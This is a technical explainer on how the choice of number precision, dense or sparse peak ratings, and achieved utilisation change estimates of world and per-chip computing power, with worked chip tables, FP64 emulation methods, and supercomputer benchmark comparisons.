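# How numeric precision and achieved speed change estimates of world computing power

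## What an estimate of world computing power adds up

World computing power is the combined speed of all the processors in use, including those in data centers, supercomputers, office servers, laptops, game consoles and phones. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they count the devices of each type, multiply each count by the speed of one device, and add up the products. Counting the devices is hard, and so is choosing a speed for each one. A chip can work many times faster on short, low-precision numbers than on long, high-precision ones, and on real tasks it almost never reaches the speed in its specification. AI accelerators, the chips built to train and run AI models, owe much of their rated speed to short numbers. So the share of the world's computing power that lies outside AI accelerators can look large or tiny, depending on whether the estimate uses speeds for long or short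 numbers.

### Work and speed

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Computing speed is the number of FLOP performed per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP relate to FLOP/s as kilowatt-hours relate to kilowatts. A chip that sustains 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) performs about 3.2e22 FLOP if it runs for a full year, or 31.5 million seconds. Some chips and tasks use whole numbers instead, so the more general unit, operations per second (OP/s), covers both whole-number and floating-point work.

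Spelling in the literature is inconsistent. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), "FLOPs" means an amount of work, while in Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* "FLOPS" means a speed. The word "compute" can mean either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates total operations from hardware capacity because some research needs many operations in total, while other research needs few operations but a lot of hardware at once.

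A published world total usually measures the computing capacity that exists at one time, such as the 15 million H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Converting capacity into an amount of computation requires a time period and an assumption about how the hardware runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, made this conversion for one site over one month, using 16-bit speeds to match OpenAI's training of GPT-4. Twenty GPT-4 runs a month, at an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP each, come to 4.2e26 FLOP a month.

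Estimates also depend on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running sum. Chips usually do both steps in one instruction, a "fused multiply-add", but specification sheets count it as two operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a large public database of AI models, uses the same convention. Some profilers (programs that count the operations of other programs) count one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Anyone who divides a profiler's count by a specification-sheet speed without checking may therefore be off by a factor of two. All figures here use the two-operation count.

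### One number in several formats

A number format sets how many bits a computer uses to store each number and what each bit does. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, and the rest hold the significand, the string of leading digits. The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 1, 8 and 23 bits for these parts, as Construction Physics explains. The exponent bits determine the format's range, which is how large or small a number can get, and the significand bits determine its precision, which is how finely it distinguishes neighboring numbers.

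The number π, 3.14159265..., shows the loss of precision as formats get shorter, and a thousand times π shows where the range gives out:

| Format | Sign / exponent / significand bits | π becomes | 1,000π becomes | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 / 11 / 52 | 3.141592653589793 | 3141.592653589793 | about 1.8e308 |
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.1415927 | 3141.5928 | about 3.4e38 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.140625 | 3136 | about 3.4e38 |
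| FP8, finer variant (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 3.25 | too large | 448 |
| FP8, wider variant (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 3 | 3072 | 57,344 |
| INT8 | whole numbers only | 3 | too large | 127 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 3 | too large | 6 |

BF16 is FP32 with 16 significand bits removed. It has the same exponent range but represents π to only about three digits. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 significand bits, so it is more precise than BF16, but its largest value is 65,504. The two FP8 variants also trade precision against range. One represents π more accurately, but only the other can represent numbers as large as a thousand times π.

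INT8 has no exponent, and FP4 can express only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Software makes these formats usable by storing one scale factor for each block of numbers. With a scale factor of 0.025, INT8 can store π as 126, which stands for 3.15. With a scale factor of 25, the same 126 stands for 3,150, about a thousand times π. Scaling makes up for the narrow range but does little for precision, and a large scale factor can round small numbers in the block to zero, as a factor of 25 does to π.

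An operation on two FP4 numbers counts the same as an operation on two FP64 numbers, so a total in OP/s means little without the number format.

### The sum, and who decides what

Written out, an estimate of world computing power has this form:

$$\text{total work} = \left(\sum_i N_i \times P_{i,f} \times u_i\right) \times T$$

$N_i$ is the number of devices of type $i$, $P_{i,f}$ is the theoretical peak rate specified for one such device in number format $f$, $u_i$ is the fraction of that peak the device achieves, and $T$ is the length of time. Without $T$, the formula gives a capacity in FLOP/s.

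Anyone estimating world computing power chooses which types of device to count, though the number of devices of each type is a fact, even if that number is poorly known. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) included only systems with AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, which excludes phones and laptops by design. They estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the capacity of all AI supercomputers.

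A chip's design determines its peak rate in each number format, but the estimator chooses which format to use. The estimator also chooses between the dense peak, which counts only operations the chip performs, and the sparse peak, often twice as high, which also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Pilz and colleagues add up advertised dense peaks and report their main trends at 16 bits. During their study period, 2019 to early 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers, so no single format describes the whole period well. A less visible choice is how to count chips that lack circuits for the chosen format. An old processor without 8-bit circuits could enter an 8-bit total at zero or at its best speed in some longer format. To decide which systems were large enough to include, Pilz and colleagues used each system's highest rate in 32-, 16- or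 8-bit arithmetic.

The achieved fraction is also physical, but it depends on both the chip and the task. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for other chips, and some tasks do not divide evenly among thousands of processors. The news report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) relays Nvidia's claim that its GB300 chips each sustained 1,258 trillion FLOP/s when training a model on sequences of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 883 trillion when training the same model on sequences of a million. An estimator who sums peak rates is in effect making the generous assumption that $u_i$ is 1 for every device.

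An estimator can add up computing over a month or a year, but data centers run day and night and home computers mostly do not. Counting every second of the year therefore overstates the home computers' contribution.

These decisions can change shares as well as totals. For the second quarter of 2026, Epoch AI measured the world's AI chips both by peak 8-bit speed and by an index of how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at the same time. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the stock had grown 2.6-fold in a year by 8-bit peak and 4.6-fold by the index. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the peak speed and about 73% of the index, because the index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index is itself a model, and it overestimated performance in at least one case. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered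 about half the throughput that Epoch AI had calculated.

### The compute of a training run

Estimators put a training run in FLOP by one of two routes. The more direct one counts operations. Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. When a language model processes a token in the forward pass, each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass the training software works out how the error depends on each layer's parameters and how it depends on each layer's inputs. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4 FLOP. So

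$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same formula by adding up the matrix multiplications in a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The derivation leaves out the computation for attention (the step that relates tokens to one another), which is reasonable for short sequences but less so for long ones. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, the formula includes only that part.

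The rule is rough for small models. Epoch AI counted the operations used to train the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and got 7.0e18 FLOP. For that model's 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, the rule gives 9.5e18 FLOP. This is about a third too high, mostly because some 60 million of the parameters form a lookup table for words and aren't used in the arithmetic. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, Epoch AI gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which the rule converts to about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

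The other method estimates computation from the hardware as chips × time × peak rate × utilization, where utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI multiplied this by 86,400 seconds a day, the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 0.3 to get 8.1e21 FLOP. It guessed the 16-bit format because OpenAI had not stated it. For another model, MedBERT, Epoch AI estimates that the unreported format and chip settings could change the answer by a factor of four. It puts typical utilization in large runs at 30–50% and prefers to count operations where it can. The European Commission (2025) describes both an architecture-based and a hardware-based approach in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

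The hardware route gives the same compute for a training run whichever number format is used, as long as the peak and the utilization refer to the same format. Suppose each chip in a run performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, and its peak is 1,000 trillion at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits. Utilization is then 40% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak, and multiplying peak by utilization gives 400 trillion in both cases. Epoch AI accordingly applies no multiplier for format when it records training compute. A stock of chips, however, has a different capacity in each format, so dividing that capacity by the fixed size of a run in FLOP gives a different answer for each format unless the utilization changes to match.

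### The reference run

The worked comparisons use a training run of 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's model Grok 4. This was the largest published estimate when the RAND Forecasting Initiative cited it in September 2025, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026.

Grok 4's training run is probably no longer the largest. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and neither they nor Epoch AI appear to have published a figure for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI can sometimes infer a model's training compute from its test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it declined to do so for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computing they do when answering. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At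 that pace, the record would reach 2.5e27 FLOP a year after Grok 4. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives an informal guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for the 2026 frontier and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model that probably used that much. The estimate for Grok 4 is also uncertain, since even Epoch AI's most secure category allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction. The running times in these comparisons are proportional to training compute, so a reader who prefers the 1.3e27 figure can multiply each of them by 2.6.

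xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and a 16-bit peak of 2.0e20 FLOP/s in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. The reference run would take 96 days on Colossus at 30% utilization and 58 days at 50%. It would take about 445 days on the largest cluster in Nvidia's GB300 test, which had 12,288 chips and sustained 1.3e19 FLOP/s.

### Why an agreement would need the total

The EU's AI Act already applies systemic-risk requirements to training runs above 1e25 FLOP, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. If states agreed to forbid runs above some size, they would most likely check compliance by tracking AI accelerators, and they would want to know what someone could do with all other hardware. To finish the reference run in 90 days, that hardware would have to sustain 6.4e19 FLOP/s on a single job. If all the uncounted processors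 in the world together fall far short of that, inspectors can ignore them. If they exceed it many times over, inspectors would need to consider whether anyone could gather enough of them and make them work together. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, but argues that restricting compute may slow this progress. If the rate held for two years, 7e18 FLOP/s over the same 90 days would be enough to match the reference run's result.

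## Why one chip has a different peak speed in each number format

A chip would reach its peak rate if all its arithmetic circuits did useful work on every tick of its clock. For a processor with identical cores (units that each run their own instructions), the formula is

$$P_f = \text{cores} \times \text{clock rate} \times \text{operations per core per cycle in format } f$$

The number format matters mainly through the last factor, which is easiest to see in an ordinary server processor.

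### Two server processors worked out

Intel's third-generation 40-core Xeon (code name Ice Lake) has 512-bit vector units, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. A row holds 8 numbers in FP64, 16 in FP32 or 64 in INT8. Each core has two of these units, and each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle on every number in its row. Each core can therefore do 2 × 16 × 2 = 64 operations per cycle in FP32 and 2 × 64 × 2 = 256 in INT8, the figures Intel (2022) publishes. The same arithmetic gives 32 in FP64. The chip has no BF16 instructions, according to WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations*.

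The fourth generation keeps the vector units and adds matrix units, which Intel calls Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). They work on eight registers, called tiles, each with up to 16 rows of 64 bytes. In INT8, one instruction multiplies a 16 × 64 block of numbers by a 64 × 16 block. This takes 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 multiplications and the same number of additions, for a total of 32,768 operations. Intel's *Performance Index* gives a peak of 2,048 INT8 operations per core per cycle, so the instruction occupies the unit for 16 cycles. The BF16 peak is 1,024 operations per core per cycle. AMX does not support FP32 or FP64, so the vector units still process those formats.

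For core counts, Intel's *借助英特尔® 高级矩阵扩展（英特尔® AMX）加速人工智能 (AI) 工作负载* (2023) compares a 40-core chip of the third generation with a 56-core chip of the fourth. The clock is harder to pin down, because these processors slow down under heavy vector and matrix loads. At an assumed 2 GHz for both, the third-generation chip peaks at 40 × 2e9 × 64 = 5.1e12 FLOP/s in FP32, and the other formats follow in the same way:

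| Format | 3rd generation, operations per core per cycle | 40 cores at 2 GHz, trillions per second | 4th generation, operations per core per cycle | 56 cores at 2 GHz, trillions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 32 | 2.6 | 32 | 3.6 |
| FP32 | 64 | 5.1 | 64 | 7.2 |
| BF16 | none | none | 1,024 | 115 |
| INT8 | 256 | 20 | 2,048 | 229 |

Assuming a single clock rate is a simplification. Intel measured a 7.8-fold speed-up from AMX in a small INT8 test on pre-production chips, close to the theoretical 8-fold gain. Fixstars, a software company, measured only a 2-fold gain over the vector units on 112 cores, and attributed the shortfall to clock speed and optimization.

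The same formula applies to GPUs. For the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, Nvidia lists 21,760 small cores and a clock of 2.407 GHz. Each core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak speed in FP32 is 104.8 trillion FLOP/s, which matches Nvidia's rating.

### Why shorter numbers run faster

A vector unit's registers and wires carry a fixed number of bits, so halving the bits in each number doubles how many numbers the unit can process at once, which doubles its rate. Multipliers shrink by more than half. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n × n single-digit products, and a hardware multiplier needs roughly one small circuit for each. An FP64 significand has 53 bits, counting the leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so its multiplier needs about 2,800 circuits. FP32 needs 576, BF16 needs 64, and the finer variant of FP8 needs 16. Going by multiplier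 area alone, a designer could replace one FP64 multiplier with almost five for FP32, but a vector unit could supply numbers to only two of them.

Matrix units avoid the supply problem by using each number many times. An INT8 vector instruction takes in 128 numbers to multiply and performs 128 operations, or one per number. The AMX instruction takes in 2,048 numbers and performs 32,768 operations, or 16 per number. The width of the wires therefore matters much less for matrix units, and their peak rate depends mostly on how much chip area the designer gives to each format.

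Halving the number of bits does not always double a chip's peak rate. On the AMX processor, going from FP32 to BF16 multiplies the rate by 16. On Nvidia's H100, the same step multiplies it by 15, while going from FP64 to FP32 does not increase it, because the H100 has matrix units for FP64 but none for full FP32. On Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, going from BF16 to FP8 multiplies the rate by 4.4. A designer can also give a short format little hardware, as Nvidia has done with INT8.

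### Peak rates of eleven chips

These are dense peak rates in trillions of operations per second. A dash means the maker rates no speed for the format.

| Chip | FP64 | FP32 | 16-bit | FP8 | INT8 | Faster 8-bit rate ÷ FP64 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon, 3rd generation (vectors only) | 2.6 | 5.1 | — | — | 20 | 8 |
| Xeon, 4th generation (AMX) | 3.6 | 7.2 | 115 | — | 229 | 64 |
| Nvidia P100 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 21.2 (FP16 only) | — | — | — |
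| Nvidia V100 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 125 (FP16 only) | — | — | — |
| Nvidia A100 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 312 | — | 624 | 32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 30 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 125 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.4 | 83 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 167 | 3,600 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 250 | 530 |
| Google TPU v6e | — | — | 918 | — | 1,836 | — |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 1.6 | 105 | 210 | 419 | 838 | 512 |

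The Xeon rows use the 2 GHz clock assumed earlier. The A100 and H100 figures come from the reseller Exxact, with the sparse rates halved. Their FP64 figures are for the matrix units; on the vector units, the A100 reaches 9.7 and the H100 reaches 34. The B200 and B300 figures are for the rack versions, calculated by dividing Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 and GB300 by the number of GPUs. The same chips are about 10% slower in eight-GPU servers, which is why *EmuGEMM* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) gives an INT8-to-FP64 ratio of 112 for the B200's generation, compared with 125 for the rack version. The Rubin figures are preliminary.

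The B300 is newer than the H100, but its FP64 rate is about a fiftieth of the H100's and its INT8 rate about a twelfth. The gaming card is also faster than the B300 in both formats, by a factor of five in INT8, and so is the AMX processor if its clock stays near 2 GHz. In FP8 and BF16, though, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Nvidia gave up speed in FP64 and INT8 to gain speed in FP4, where the dense rate rose from 10 to 15 quadrillion operations per second between the B200 and the B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Rubin brings the FP64 rate back to about the level of the H100's vector units but leaves the INT8 rate low.

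Replacing 1,000 H100s with 1,000 B300s raises a site's capacity 2.5-fold in FP8 but cuts it to 8% of its previous level in INT8 and 2% in FP64. A world total "at 8 bits" is therefore ambiguous unless the estimator says which 8-bit format it uses. Before the B300, this hardly mattered for Nvidia's data-center chips, because those that had both formats ran them at the same speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares each chip's on-paper 8-bit rate with the H100's FP8 rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 of an H100. A B300 counts as 2.5 H100s by its FP8 rate but would count as only 0.08 by its INT8 rate.

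Extrapolating missing rates can produce large errors for chips like this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, published on the day of the chip's launch, lists inferred rates of 7,500 trillion operations per second for INT8 and 68 trillion for FP64, both with question marks. Both guesses fitted the trend but were more than 40 times too high. Exxact still lists a sparse INT8 rate for the B300 that is more than 20 times what Nvidia's tables imply.

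### What to enter for a format the chip lacks

When a chip lacks a format, it is better to count it at its fastest rate among the formats that can hold every value of the missing one. Counting it as zero is usually wrong, since the chip can do the same work in a longer format. FP16 can hold every INT8 and FP8 value exactly, so the P100 counts as 21.2 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit total and the V100 as 125 trillion, which gives them 8-bit-to-FP64 ratios of 4 and 16. The A100 counts as 312 trillion in an FP8 total, which is its 16-bit rate. The third-generation Xeon counts as 5.1 trillion in a BF16 total, which is its FP32 rate.

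The V100 is harder to rate in BF16 because it doesn't support that format. It does support FP16, which also uses 16 bits but has a narrower range. Under a strict reading of the rule, BF16 work runs in FP32, at 15.7 trillion operations per second. If software rescales the numbers to fit FP16's range, the V100 runs at 125 trillion, eight times as fast. An estimator can avoid the problem by heading the column "16-bit" instead of "BF16" and entering 125 trillion.

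The rule also makes the B300's drop in INT8 speed smaller. BF16 represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, so software could convert INT8 values to BF16 and multiply them at up to 2,500 trillion operations per second, 15 times the native INT8 rate. Sums in FP32 would stay exact up to about 16.8 million, which is enough for at least 1,000 products before the software has to move the total elsewhere. By this measure, the B300 is slightly faster than the H100 on INT8 work. An estimator has to decide whether the column measures a chip's native speed in each format or the speed it could reach by converting to another format, and apply the same choice to every chip.

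The rule doesn't work in reverse, because a chip with only short formats can't hold an FP64 number in one of them. The TPU should therefore count as zero in an FP64 total, unless the estimator accepts emulation. Pilz and colleagues leave out systems that support no format of 32 bits or fewer, which is convenient, but such a system could still do AI arithmetic at its FP64 speed.

### Ratings that are easy to misread

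Nvidia often prints the sparse rate as the main figure, though its GPUs can reach it only when two of every four neighboring values in a matrix are zero. For a server with eight B200s, Nvidia lists 72 quadrillion FLOP/s in FP8, with a footnote that the dense rate is half. The dense rate per GPU is therefore 4.5 quadrillion, but anyone who misses the footnote gets 9. For Rubin, Nvidia switched to dense figures in most formats and lists 140 quadrillion for eight GPUs. Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B200 when both rates are dense, but comparing the listed figures directly gives a ratio of only 1.9.

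Halving the sparse rate doesn't always give the dense rate. In FP4, eight B300s have a sparse rate of 144 quadrillion operations per second and a dense rate of 108 quadrillion, a ratio of 1.33. Rubin is rated at 50 quadrillion sparse for running models and 35 quadrillion dense for training them.

On gaming GPUs, peak speed also depends on the precision of the running sum. Matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and in a short format small products are soon lost to rounding. Once a sum in FP16 reaches 2,048, adding 0.5 leaves it unchanged, because neighboring FP16 numbers are then 2 apart. Software therefore often keeps the sum in FP32, even when the numbers it multiplies are shorter. Using FP32 sums doesn't change the rated speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, but it halves the RTX 5090's, from 419 to 209.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and from 838 to 419 trillion in FP8. Nvidia's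 two previous gaming flagships, the RTX 4090 and RTX 3090, also lose half their FP16 speed. INT8 avoids this slowdown because its sums are whole numbers. The largest figure Nvidia gives for the RTX 5090, 3,352 trillion "AI TOPS", is a sparse FP4 rate, 16 times the card's dense BF16 rate.

Some tables mix up vector and matrix rates. The confusion usually involves TF32, a format for matrix units that has the exponent range of FP32 but only 10 significand bits. Exxact labels its TF32 column "FP32 Tensor Core" and gives 989 trillion for the H100, which is a sparse rate. Copying this figure into an FP32 total overstates the H100 by a factor of 15. Tom's Hardware's later comparison lists the B200's TF32 rate of 1,120 trillion as its FP32 rate, but gives the B300 its true vector rate of 83 trillion. This makes the B300 appear to have lost over 90% of its FP32 speed, although Nvidia rates the server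 versions of the two chips identically. The same comparison lists the B200's dense FP8 rate beside the B300's sparse one, so the B300 appears more than twice as fast in FP8, where it made no gain.

Makers of phone and laptop processors often advertise only one figure, typically the INT8 rate of the neural processing unit, a small matrix unit for running AI models on the device. Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion operations per second from this unit in laptops branded Copilot+. Estimators can't safely convert such a figure to another format because the ratio between formats varies by chip. INT8 runs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on an H100, four times as fast on an RTX 5090 when the 16-bit results are summed in FP32, and a fifteenth as fast on a B300. For FP32 and FP64, it is safer to ignore the advertised figure and apply the peak-rate formula to the device's ordinary cores and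 graphics processor. For example, a laptop might have eight 3 GHz cores, each with two 256-bit vector units that together perform 32 FP32 operations per cycle. Its cores would peak at 8 × 3e9 × 32 = 0.77 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, about a fiftieth of the 40 trillion required for Copilot+.

Multiplying the number of chips by the dense peak of each chip can reveal some errors in published totals. Pilz and colleagues give the supercomputer Summit a 16-bit performance of 3.5e19 FLOP/s. Summit had 27,648 V100s, each with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, for a total of 3.5e18 FLOP/s, ten times less. The lower figure also fits their statement that Colossus, at 2.0e20 FLOP/s, has over 50 times Summit's performance.

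### FP64 results from low-precision units

A chip with almost no FP64 circuits can still multiply matrices to FP64 accuracy. Software splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast low-precision units and combines the results. The most common method, the Ozaki scheme, has two versions.

Scheme I works like long multiplication. A calculator that can only multiply two-digit numbers can find 1,234 × 5,678 from 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, adding the results with the right number of zeros. Similarly, software scales the numbers in each row or column to a common exponent, cuts each number into *p* slices of up to 8 bits, and multiplies the slices in INT8. These products are exact because the hardware adds them as 32-bit whole numbers. The software skips pairs of slices too small to affect the answer, which leaves *p*(*p* + 1)/2 matrix multiplications. Lu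 and colleagues explain that FP64 accuracy takes about eight slices, and therefore 36 INT8 matrix multiplications for each FP64 one.

Dividing the INT8 peak by 36 gives a ceiling for the emulated FP64 rate. On the H100 the ceiling is 55 trillion FLOP/s, below the 67 trillion of the chip's native FP64 units. On the B200 it is 139 trillion, above the native 40 trillion. Measurements fit this pattern. Lu and colleagues report that the version of Scheme I in Nvidia's cuBLAS software library runs 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on a B200. On chips of the H100's generation, it is faster than native FP64 only with five slices or fewer, which carry about 40 bits of precision, compared with 53 in FP64.

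Much of the gap between theoretical and achieved speed comes from moving data. A simple program runs the 36 multiplications one after another, repeatedly loads the same slices from memory, and stores every partial result. EmuGEMM, software by Lu and colleagues, does all 36 in one pass and loads each slice once. It sustained up to 1,639 trillion INT8 operations per second on a Hopper GPU, the H100's generation, and up to 3,654 trillion on a B200, just over 80% of peak on each. If it held those rates with eight slices, it would deliver about 46 trillion FP64 operations per second on the Hopper GPU and 102 trillion on the B200.

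Scheme II multiplies small remainders instead of large numbers, so the number of multiplications grows only in proportion to the precision. For example, to multiply 17 by 23, one can divide each by 7, 11 and 13. The remainders are 3, 6 and 4 for 17, and 2, 1 and 10 for 23. Multiplying these in pairs and taking remainders again gives 6, 6 and 1. The only whole number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves these remainders is 391, which is 17 times 23. For matrices of complex numbers, Lu and colleagues measured Scheme II at up to 5.5 times the speed of Nvidia's native FP64 routine on the B200 and 2.3 times on Hopper.

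Nvidia's cuts to INT8 speed have pushed FP64 emulation toward FP8. On Rubin, using 36 INT8 multiplications for each FP64 multiplication would cap the emulated rate at 7 trillion FLOP/s, well below the native 33 trillion. FP8 units can also multiply small whole numbers exactly, though each remainder must be split into several parts. In *Ozaki 2.5*, Matsuoka (2026) counts 37 FP8 multiplications for each FP64 multiplication, with 12 divisors. This gives theoretical ceilings of 135 trillion FLOP/s for the GB300, almost 100 times its native FP64 rate, and 473 trillion for Rubin.

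Matsuoka expects large matrices on Rubin to reach only about 235 trillion, because the chip must repeatedly convert the FP64 inputs into remainders as it works through the blocks of a large result. These figures come from a performance model, and Matsuoka did not run the method on either chip. The published accuracy proof covers software that rounds its inputs to the nearest value, so it does not cover the FP8 version in use, which cuts off the extra digits.

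Emulating FP64 doesn't require a data-center chip, or even FP64 instructions. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) tested FP8 and FP16 versions on a GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a cheap gaming card, and also emulated the remaining FP64 steps. The test used square matrices of random numbers between 1 and 10. Because these numbers are similar in size, the number of multiplications stays fixed. Matrices that mix very large and very small numbers can need more slices, and so more multiplications. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends both Ozaki schemes to 4-bit units.

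Emulation gives a chip a second FP64 rate. Nvidia rates Rubin at 33 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 and at 200 trillion for "FP64 DGEMM", the standard routine for multiplying FP64 matrices. The higher rate comes from emulation, according to the data sheet. In one table on Nvidia's website, the footnote on the DGEMM row reads only "Dense specification", so a reader could easily mistake 200 trillion for the speed of the chip's FP64 circuits. Rubin's ratio of 8-bit to FP64 speed is 530 with the native rate and 88 with the emulated one.

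The emulated rate applies only to matrix multiplication. A program that mostly adds long lists of FP64 numbers still runs at the native rate at best. Emulation also uses the same circuits as FP8 operations, so a chip can't reach both rates at once, and adding them would count its capacity twice. An FP64 total that covers all kinds of work should therefore use native rates. For a total that covers only FP64 matrix multiplication, the emulated rate is better where it is higher. Using it moves the B300 from near the bottom of the table to above the H100, provided real software reaches at least half of Matsuoka's ceiling.

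## Peak and measured speeds of supercomputers

Supercomputer operators often measure how fast their machines solve a standard problem, so an estimator can compare rated and achieved speed. The main public record is TOP500, which lists the 500 fastest machines with submitted results every June and November. It publishes scores from three benchmarks, HPL, HPCG and HPL-MxP. All three measure speed in FLOP/s on systems of linear equations, but their scores differ greatly. Aurora, a supercomputer in Illinois, scores about 2,000 times higher on HPL-MxP than on HPCG. The scores below are in PFLOP/s (1e15 FLOP/s) and EFLOP/s (1e18 FLOP/s).

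### HPL and HPCG

HPL (High-Performance Linpack) determines a machine's place on the list. It solves *n* equations with *n* unknowns in FP64, and nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The program subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to eliminate an unknown, then does the same with the smaller system that remains. When *m* unknowns are left, it updates about *m*² numbers with one multiplication and one subtraction each. Summing 2*m*² over all the steps gives about ⅔*n*³ operations. With a smaller term for the remaining work, the score for a run that takes *t* seconds is

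$$R = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}n^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}n^2}{t}$$

The operation count depends only on *n*, so a program can't raise its score by doing unnecessary arithmetic.

*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives *n* = 37,647,359 for the HPL run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that took first place in June 2026. The run takes 3.6e22 FLOP, or about four and a half hours at the measured 2.198 EFLOP/s. The matrix alone fills 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. HPL averages 25 million operations for each number in the matrix, so a well-written program can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. The speed of the FP64 circuits is therefore the main limit on HPL. The ten fastest machines sustain 51% (Aurora) to 82% (Fugaku, in Japan) of their FP64 peak, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

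HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves a sparse system of equations, in which each equation contains only a few of the unknowns. Simulations of heat, air flow or mechanical stress produce such systems because each point on a grid interacts directly only with its neighbors. The program starts with a guess and improves it by going through the matrix repeatedly. The score is based on the FP64 operations on the nonzero entries and on the vectors of unknowns. If a tuned version needs more iterations than the standard program, the extra iterations take time but don't add to the score.

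In each pass, the processor uses a matrix entry for only one multiplication and one addition. An entry typically occupies 12 bytes, 8 for its value and 4 for its position, so the processor must fetch 6 bytes per operation. LineShine's 45,360 processors can each read about 4 trillion bytes a second from their fastest memory. Together they could do at most 30 PFLOP/s of this work, however fast their arithmetic circuits were. LineShine scores 22.0 PFLOP/s on HPCG, which is 73% of this rough memory limit but only 0.8% of its FP64 peak.

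Some real programs run at similar speeds. Dongarra reports that a simulation of a brain with 100 trillion synapses ran at 24.4 PFLOP/s on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes (computers with two processors each). That is 1.1% of those nodes' FP64 peak. Programs built around large matrix multiplications, such as HPL, can run much closer to peak.

### What an HPL-MxP score counts

HPL-MxP also solves a dense linear system to FP64 accuracy, but it does most of the arithmetic in a lower-precision format. It first uses that format to factor the matrix into two triangular matrices, which make the system easier to solve. These factors give an approximate solution, which the program then corrects in FP64.

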